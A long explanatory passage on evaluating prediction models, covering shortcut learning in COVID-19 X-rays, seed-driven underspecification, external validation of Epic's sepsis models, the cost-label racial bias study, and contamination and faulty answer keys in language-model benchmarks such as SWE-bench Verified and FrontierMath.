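The pneumonia results suggest that a network can score well on a COVID-19 dataset by recognising the hospital, if the images of infected patients come mostly from one hospital and the other images from another. Performance can also drop without any change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 model with an AUROC of 0.76 on held-out images from its original dataset of 9,860 patients. Its AUROC was 0.67 on a second dataset of 5,893 patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ended 11 months later. A shortcut could explain the drop, but so could a change in the patients or the disease.

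A more direct way to find a shortcut is to change what counts as a case. For *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, researchers trained models on a British dataset and tested them on patients in Leeds and Spain. For some of the Leeds patients, they also knew who had pneumonia from other causes, so they created a second version of the test in which any pneumonia counted as positive. If a COVID-19 detector does as well on that version as on the original, it is probably detecting pneumonia in general. The second version needs no new images, but it requires a record of the patients' other diagnoses.

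#### What it costs to catch a shortcut

In their quickest check, Zech and colleagues ranked records by hospital alone, without using the images. This takes minutes, and analysts can do the same with the scanner, the ward or the date if someone recorded them. If the ranking does nearly as well as the model, they should suspect that the model relies on a shortcut. They can also train a second network to predict the hospital from the images, which takes one more training run. If it succeeds, a shortcut is available, but the first network may not use it.

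Both checks work only for cues that somebody thinks of. An external test can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, if the cue is absent or relates differently to the outcome at the new site. But it takes much more work, because at Indiana's rate of pneumonia, a hospital would need about 20,000 labelled X-rays to collect 200 cases.

### Underspecification

In a hospital where every seriously ill patient is X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and nobody else is, one model could predict serious illness from the lungs and another from signs of the portable machine. Both would do well on held-out images from that hospital, and nothing in its data would show which was better. If the hospital started using portable machines for everyone, only the model that used the lungs would keep working.

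Underspecification is the situation in which many different models fit the data equally well but behave differently in use. The models that do almost as well as the best one form the Rashomon set, named after a Japanese film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, define this set as

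R(ε) = all models f in H for which L(f) ≤ L* + ε

where H is the range of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average error on the test data, L* is the lowest error that any model in H achieves, and ε is the extra error that people are willing to overlook.

The fitting procedure picks one member of this set. For a neural network the choice is partly random, because the weights start at random values and the program works through the records in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so developers who change it will get a different network from the same data. Miller and Blume cite D'Amour and colleagues (2022) for the concern that such differences can matter in use even when overall scores do not show them.

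#### How far one patient's prediction can move

Miller and Blume trained several types of model 100 times each and compared their predictions for the same 10,000 test cases. In one set of experiments they drew a new training sample each time, and in another they kept the sample and changed only the random seed. They used simulated patients, so they knew each patient's true risk.

By the usual measures there was almost nothing to choose between the models. With 500 training patients, average accuracy across new samples ranged from 72.4% to 73.8%, and with 5,000 it was about 74% for every type. But the predictions for individuals varied a great deal. The table covers patients with a true risk of 40–50%, and gives the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of a patient's 100 predictions, in percentage points:

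| Model | New sample of 500 | Same 500, new seed | New sample of 5,000 | Same 5,000, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact fitting | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random fitting | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

When trained on 500 patients, the neural network could give the same person predictions almost 50 points apart, depending on which patients the team happened to sample.

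Miller and Blume conclude that changing the seed can matter about as much as drawing a new sample. This seems too strong for 500 patients, where changing the seed moved the network's predictions less than a third as much as a new sample did. With 5,000 patients, it moved them 60% as much. More data greatly reduced the variation between samples but had a smaller effect on the variation between seeds.

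They also attribute the variation mainly to the flexibility of neural networks, but their own figures suggest that the fitting method matters too. The middle row of the table shows a logistic regression with six parameters, fitted by adjusting its weights on small random batches of records. With 5,000 patients, its predictions varied slightly more from seed to seed than those of the network, which had 33,841 parameters. This kind of regression has a single best solution, so the procedure probably stopped near that solution without reaching it. Exact fitting removes the variation for a model this simple, but it isn't available for a neural network.

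#### Whether the variation matters

A patient's predicted risk can change a lot without changing what a doctor does. Miller and Blume therefore also measured how often two of the 100 models disagreed about whether a patient was above the simulation's threshold for action, a risk of about 53%. When neural networks were trained on 5,000 patients and differed only in their random seed, pairs of them disagreed 11% of the time about patients with a true risk of 50–60%, and almost never about patients below 40% or above 60%.

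These disagreements may do less harm than they seem. The expected benefits and harms of treatment balance at the threshold, so for a patient whose true risk is close to it, treating and not treating are about equally good on average. The stronger objection is that the decision is arbitrary. Two patients with the same records could receive different treatment because their hospitals' networks were trained with different random seeds, and that would be hard to justify to the untreated patient.

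Miller and Blume repeated the experiments on data from GUSTO-I, a trial in heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The neural network's predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, mostly among high-risk patients. The threshold for action was also about 7%, so most of these patients would have stayed above it whichever network their doctors used. The models were 92% and 93% accurate, which means little because predicting that everybody would survive is also 93% accurate. However, the models also scored similarly on a measure of the probabilities themselves.

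Instead of applying a threshold, some hospitals offer a fixed number of places on a programme to the patients with the highest risk scores, so even small changes in the ranking can decide who gets in. Miller and Blume cite an earlier study by Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, in which retraining the same network on the same data substantially changed the order of the high-risk patients. They also cite a 2026 study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, in which models for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein) ranked patients about equally well overall but gave individuals risk estimates that differed enough to change their treatment.

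#### What it costs to catch underspecification

Retraining a model with new seeds reveals this kind of variation, and each repeat costs as much as the original training run. A hundred repeats are affordable for a network with 34,000 parameters, but not for the largest language models, where even a second full run would be a major expense. Developers who can afford the repeats could also average the models' predictions, which would remove most of the variation between seeds. They would then have to run many models instead of one, and averaging does not help if all the models rely on the same shortcut.

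Retraining also can't show which of several equally accurate models will stay accurate when conditions change. That takes a stress test, a set of cases on which the models' possible strategies give different answers. In the X-ray example, these would be portable images of patients who are not very ill. Running the test takes very little computing, but someone has to guess what to vary and then find or create the cases. A test at another hospital can distinguish some of these strategies without that guess, because scanners, patients and staff habits all differ there.

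## Whether a model works in a new place: the case of sepsis prediction

Even without leakage or shortcuts, a model can do well at one hospital and badly at another because the hospitals have different patients and treat them differently. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The best-documented case is a sepsis model from Epic, which has about 41% of the American inpatient market for electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals have installed the model, and researchers have tested it at many of them.

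### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be a patient's measurements and y the outcome. The mix of patients, P(x), the outcome rate, P(y), and the risk for a patient with given measurements, P(y | x), can all change.

Suppose a model gives low-risk patients a 1% chance of sepsis and high-risk patients a 20% chance, and both figures are correct. At a general hospital with 900 low-risk patients and 100 high-risk ones, the model's AUROC is 0.80. At a specialist hospital with 200 low-risk patients and 800 high-risk ones, the predicted risks are still correct, but the AUROC falls to 0.61 because most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient now consist of two high-risk people, who have the same predicted risk.

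If the outcome rate changes but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, the AUROC stays the same but calibration gets worse. The AUROC compares a random sick patient with a random healthy one, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. But if 3% of the original patients had sepsis and 6% of the new ones do, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of nearly 19%. Analysts can correct this by multiplying everyone's odds by the same number.

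A change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome is harder to correct. An antibiotic order is strong evidence of infection at a hospital that reserves antibiotics for suspected infections, but weak evidence at one that gives them before most operations. A model trained at the first hospital will overestimate the risk of sepsis for many patients at the second.

| What changes | AUROC | Calibration |
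|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | Can rise or fall | Holds if the model was right about each kind of patient |
| Outcome rate | Stays the same | Breaks, but one correction to all predictions repairs it |
| Relation between measurements and outcome | Often falls | Usually breaks, and analysts may have to refit the model on new outcomes |

Real hospitals differ in all three ways at once, so a lower score rarely has a single explanation. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes an intensive care model whose AUROC was 0.84 on held-out American data and 0.67 in Berlin. Both the patients and the definition of sepsis differed. The Berlin records had no laboratory cultures, so the researchers had to infer infections from courses of antibiotics. The model also used the absence of a measurement as a predictor, and hospitals differ in what they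 measure.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to separate these causes. They train a network to compress and reconstruct the records of the original patients. The network reconstructs the records of unfamiliar kinds of patients badly, so a larger error means a new patient is less like the original group. Analysts can then test the prediction model separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients. If the model fails on the familiar ones, a different mix of patients cannot be the whole explanation. When the team tried this on Dutch heart-valve patients, some models that performed poorly overall did as well as expected on certain subgroups, and others had acceptable average results but performed poorly on some subgroups.

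### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression that turns a patient's record, including any antibiotic orders, into a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Epic developed it with data from three health organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). HealthDay (2021), a medical news service, reported that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. For every 1,000 stays, the model raised about 180 alerts and caught 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis.

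Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and do not capture what matters to patients. Epic also objected to the claim that the model was secret, telling Fierce Healthcare that customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs. Hospitals would still need to test the model on local patients to know how well it works on them.

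Lyons and colleagues (2023) then studied the Epic sepsis model in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network, and found that its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Its AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the least sepsis (4–5%).

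This pattern fits the example of the specialist hospital, since sepsis is harder to pick out among patients who are all very ill. But a different mix of patients probably doesn't explain everything, because it would have left good calibration intact, and calibration at Michigan was poor, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

#### Predictions made before doctors acted

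An alert is much less useful if the doctor has already ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore scored version 1 in three ways on the same 77,582 Michigan hospital stays:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
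| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered a relevant test or treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can reveal poor circulation) before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent performance came from using these orders, which is a form of leakage.

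The 0.47 probably makes version 1 look slightly worse than it was. Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay for other patients was 86 hours. A longer stay contains more scores, so the highest is likely to be higher by chance. A useful early warning should still have performed well despite this bias.

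Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found the same problem with timing in two emergency departments in Houston. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Only 14.7% of patients with sepsis had an alert in the six hours before it began.

#### The pooled figure

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Two of the studies took place at Michigan over overlapping periods, and the third was the study of nine hospitals. The pooled figure therefore covers fewer independent places than a reader might expect from its 922,754 patients.

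It is also an average of very different results. Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than chance. A hospital deciding whether to use version 1 would have learned more from the range of 0.54 to 0.72 than from the average.

Epic's index for detecting patients who are getting worse did better, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Its model for predicting death within a year had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's tests.

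### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems. At each site they picked the alert threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

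| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Stays with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

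Michigan's sepsis rate, sensitivity and specificity determine its positive predictive value. Of 10,000 stays, 410 would involve sepsis, and the model would catch 60% of those, or 246. It would also raise false alerts for 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. So 246 of its 1,876 alerts, or 13%, would be correct. If sepsis had been as common at Michigan as in Oregon, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given 19%, about halfway to Oregon's 26%. The rest of the difference comes from Oregon's higher specificity.

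The thresholds matter most to a hospital about to start using the model. Version 2's scores are not probabilities, and a threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the model would have missed more than 40% of the sepsis cases there.

#### Tuning and exclusions

All four health systems tuned the model on their own patients before the test, so the results do not measure how well it works as delivered. The test was closer to an internal validation on later patients than to an external validation.

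The test also excluded 10–30% of sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. No model could have given much warning of these cases, so the exclusion is reasonable for judging predictions. But staff still have to recognise these patients without the model's help. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

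#### Comparing the two versions

The rise from 0.63 in 2021 to version 2's 0.82 at Michigan should not be credited entirely to the new model. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 on the same patients as version 2 in the 2026 study, it scored between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site. Its best result was well above anything in the study of nine hospitals.

This is probably because the 2026 study included emergency patients who soon went home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals, 68% of which were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from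 the emergency department.

Version 2 nevertheless did better than version 1 on every measure at all four sites. It also relies less on what doctors have already noticed. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first relevant order, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, to 0.75, when they stopped counting at the first lactate test.

Dutta and colleagues' study had one clear advantage because doctors could not see the scores. At the other four health systems, an alert could have led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so they would have made the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 went live, which makes a large effect unlikely. The earlier model had also been producing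 alerts at all four sites.

The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same scores, it was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. The 0.94 came from a definition that included fewer than half as many cases as the one the hospitals had used to train the model.

### Scoring each stay or each prediction

All the version 2 figures so far treat a hospital stay as one unit, so the model succeeds if its score passes the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. Researchers can instead judge every score separately, by whether sepsis began within the next few hours.

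Suppose a patient develops sepsis 20 hours after arrival, and the score passes the threshold at hour 2 and stays above it. If each stay is counted once, this is one correct alert. Version 2 produces a score every 15 minutes, so 72 scores are above the threshold between hour 2 and hour 20. If each score is counted separately, and is correct only when sepsis develops within four hours, the last 16 are correct and the other 56 are false alarms. A patient who stays above the threshold for a day and never develops sepsis adds 96 false alarms when scores are counted, but only one when stays are counted.

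This is why the positive predictive value in Wong and colleagues' study fell from 13–26% per stay to only 2–4% per prediction with a four-hour window. The AUROC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.86. It falls partly because patients with long, complicated stays contribute hundreds of scores each and are the hardest for the model to rank. When each stay counts once, these patients have no more influence than someone who went home after a few hours.

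In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored an untuned version 2 on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. They argue that the per-stay figure is biased upwards. For patients with sepsis, they looked only at the eight hours before onset, which left out false alarms on earlier days. Patients without sepsis usually stayed only a few hours, so the model had little time to raise false alarms about them.

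Tuttle and colleagues got their 0.62 by calculating a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaging them, which excludes any gain from sepsis being more common soon after arrival. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with Wong and colleagues' 0.75 to 0.86, and it is weak evidence that the model performs worse without tuning.

Scoring by prediction doesn't always give a lower AUROC than scoring by patient. In the Berlin study, the AUROC was about the same whether the researchers used every score or only each patient's highest.

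Neither method matches what a nurse experiences. If the hospital silences repeat alerts, she sees fewer than 56 false alarms but more than one. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, which greatly reduced their number but left most of the remaining alerts false. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, silencing also lowered the AUROC per prediction to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. A hospital should use the figures per stay if an alert puts a patient on a watchlist, and the figures per prediction if each alert interrupts someone.

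An alert that counts as early may still come after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and on average would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the formal criteria. The median warning from version 2 was 7 to 10 hours at Michigan and Oregon, but about 2 hours at Emory and 4 at MetroHealth.

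### Epic's reply

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said Patel and colleagues had mostly reviewed first-generation models. It cited the test at four health systems as independent validation of its current sepsis model, and said it already advises customers to validate and customise models locally.

The reply is fair about version 2, since the pooled 0.65 includes no data on it. But Epic's figures from August 2025 show more than 100 health care organisations still using version 1, compared with 95 on version 2. And in the test that Epic cites, at least 74% of alerts were false at every site, even after local tuning.

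### A model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, seems to have lost little performance at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

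This shows that a sepsis model can work well far from where it was built, but not that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's version 2, which scored 0.90 and 0.92 at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. The four sites belong to one organisation, so they probably resemble each other more than four hospitals picked at random would.

Sepsis Watch also produced false alarms despite its high AUROC. Its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value across all thresholds, was between 0.18 and 0.25. Dutta and colleagues found 0.24 for version 2, although this measure depends on how common sepsis is.

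### The case for local validation

Wong et al. and Patel et al. both conclude that hospitals should test these models on their own patients. Patel et al. also advise running a model silently before it produces alerts, and setting aside money to keep monitoring it.

An AUROC describes a model at a particular place and time, so a study from elsewhere is useful to a hospital only if results vary little between places. For version 1 they varied widely, even within one network. The threshold and the positive predictive value, which determine how many alerts staff receive and how many are worth acting on, also depend on local patients. Since patients and treatments change over time, even a local result goes out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in its title. If so, hospitals should replace the one-off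 external study with repeated local tests.

Hospitals need local tests, but these cannot replace external ones. A hospital that tunes a model on its own records and tests it on its own patients cannot easily detect when the model relies on a shortcut. Tests at several different kinds of hospital give some idea of how fragile a model is and help buyers decide which models deserve a local trial.

A local AUROC also does not show whether the alerts help patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where a commercial model performed worse than its vendor had reported. After staff started using it, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, but that could easily be due to chance, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out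 other causes for the faster treatment. A hospital that had looked only at the model's accuracy might have rejected a model that improved care.

### What a small hospital can afford

The argument for local validation comes mostly from large academic centres, which have plenty of patients and analysts. Dutta and colleagues' study included two critical access hospitals, small hospitals that mostly serve rural areas. Together, the two had 11,215 encounters and 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months.

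Those 102 cases were enough to estimate the AUROC fairly well, at 0.89 with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.92. Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely. If a model caught 60% of 102 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. A hospital of this size would see about 110 cases a year, so repeated local tests would detect a collapse in performance but not a gradual decline. If sensitivity fell from 60% to 50% between one year and the next, for example, the hospital could not reliably distinguish the fall from chance.

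Tuning is even less feasible, because Epic recommends using at least 35,000 local encounters, which one of these hospitals would need nearly three years to collect. The two hospitals avoided the problem because they belong to a large network, which trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from all its sites. An independent hospital might have to use version 2 untuned. Tuttle and colleagues' result of 0.86 per stay suggests that this need not be disastrous, but testing tuned and untuned versions on the same patients would provide much better evidence.

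Small hospitals can do some useful checks with little staff time. They can count how many alerts a threshold would produce by running the model silently for a few weeks, without knowing who had sepsis. To estimate the positive predictive value, staff need to review only the patients with alerts. If the model flagged 5% of patients, one of these hospitals would have 100 alerts to review after about two months. At ten minutes per record, the review would take about 17 hours. If 15 of the 100 alerts were correct, the true share would probably be between 8% and 22%, which is precise enough to decide whether nurses could cope. The review would not show how many cases the model had missed, because that requires searching the records of patients without alerts.

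To detect missed cases and gradual decline in the model's performance, small hospitals would do better to pool their results with similar hospitals. The four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues did something similar. Each ran the same analysis and shared only the results, so no patient's data left its site. Ten small hospitals together could track sensitivity about three times as precisely as one could alone. Each would still need to keep reviewing its own alerts, because the pooled figure would not reveal a hospital that differed from the rest.

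## Whether a test measures the right thing

A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients still has to decide what counts as sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' study, that choice clearly changed the AUROC.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test or label measures what people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Low construct validity is a different problem from a shortcut, where a model predicts the right thing from the wrong cue. A model with a bad label predicts the wrong thing, even though the cues it uses may be sensible. Held-out data and tests at other hospitals can't reveal a bad label if analysts score the model against that same label.

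### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use models to find candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

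The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their care the following year.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the cut-off for the top 3% | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the model was well calibrated for cost. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. At the same score, they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

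Both results can be true because care for Black patients costs about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the cost difference, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination.

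To measure the effect of the label, the team trained three new models in the same way on the same data, and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients whom each model put in the top 3% of a held-out third of the data:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
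| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness, but the model missed some expensive patients.

In the paper's best-known estimate, removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which isn't known when a model makes its prediction. It also brought in only Black patients, although some White patients below the cut-off were probably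 sicker than the ones above it. The 26.7% figure is therefore a better guide to what changing the label could achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had more chronic conditions than other patients with the same scores, and a new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%. Doctors' judgement had done much less to reduce the bias. Of the patients who enrolled at the hospital, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random choice among patients with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance.

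Cost was a defensible label. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries used cost to judge the ten most widely used models of this kind. A health system that only wanted to find expensive patients could reasonably call the model valid. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because doctors can't record a condition in someone they never see. Choosing patients for the programme requires knowing who would benefit most from extra help, and illness is only a proxy for that.

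Cost and illness are highly correlated, so a quick check of the label would have been reassuring. The team found the bias only when it compared the two races on a second measure of health. Any hospital with electronic records could make the same comparison, but someone has to suspect a problem with the label first.

### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

Obermeyer and colleagues could suggest a better label because the model was used for one task. General-purpose models are used for many, so developers try to measure broad abilities instead, such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs that a group of benchmarks measures such an ability. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on the others (convergent validity), and the scores should be less closely related to scores for different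 abilities (discriminant validity). These signs are useful but not conclusive, because scores on the mathematics benchmarks would also be correlated if developers had trained their models on the questions in all of them.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024. They divide a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

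About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models. On a benchmark with 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a lead of one or two points may be due to chance.

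The choice of questions can also limit what a score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

The review's counts depend on judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

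### Contamination

Contamination is a form of leakage in which a language model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train these models on huge amounts of public text. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the originals were in their training data.

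Some of the most direct evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an earlier benchmark. Each problem comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report and the code, and writes a fix that must pass a set of hidden tests. The original programmers' fixes and the projects' release notes are public.

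In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only that problem's ID.

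This proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but not that seeing them raised their scores. Better evidence of an effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter with a particular name, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, GPT-5.2 mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

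Benchmark authors can reduce contamination by keeping questions private, or by holding some back to compare with the published ones. But private questions make it harder for outsiders to check the answer key, and answer keys contain more errors than many people assumed.

### Audits of faulty benchmarks

OpenAI also audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix would fail if it used any other name.

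Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. So most of the remaining room for improvement was in problems that a competent programmer could fail through no fault of their own. The audit probably missed tests that wrongly accept a bad fix, because it covered only problems that a model often failed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

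OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. A closer review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the tasks the filter passed.

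The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was a lax test that would let an incomplete fix pass. That leaves about 25% with other faults, most of which make a correct solution likely to fail. A model that used only the instructions and the code is therefore unlikely to score much above 75%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%. Models must have passed some of these faulty tasks because they guessed the unstated requirements or had already learned them.

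The errors in Epoch AI's FrontierMath are more surprising because expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI initially estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 others, 42% in all, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

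The first estimate may have been so low because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily repeat the author's mistake. AI reviewers can attempt every problem from scratch, but they will miss an error if they make the same one. They also depend on the kind of ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. It is therefore important for humans to check the flagged problems, and worth having them check some unflagged ones too.

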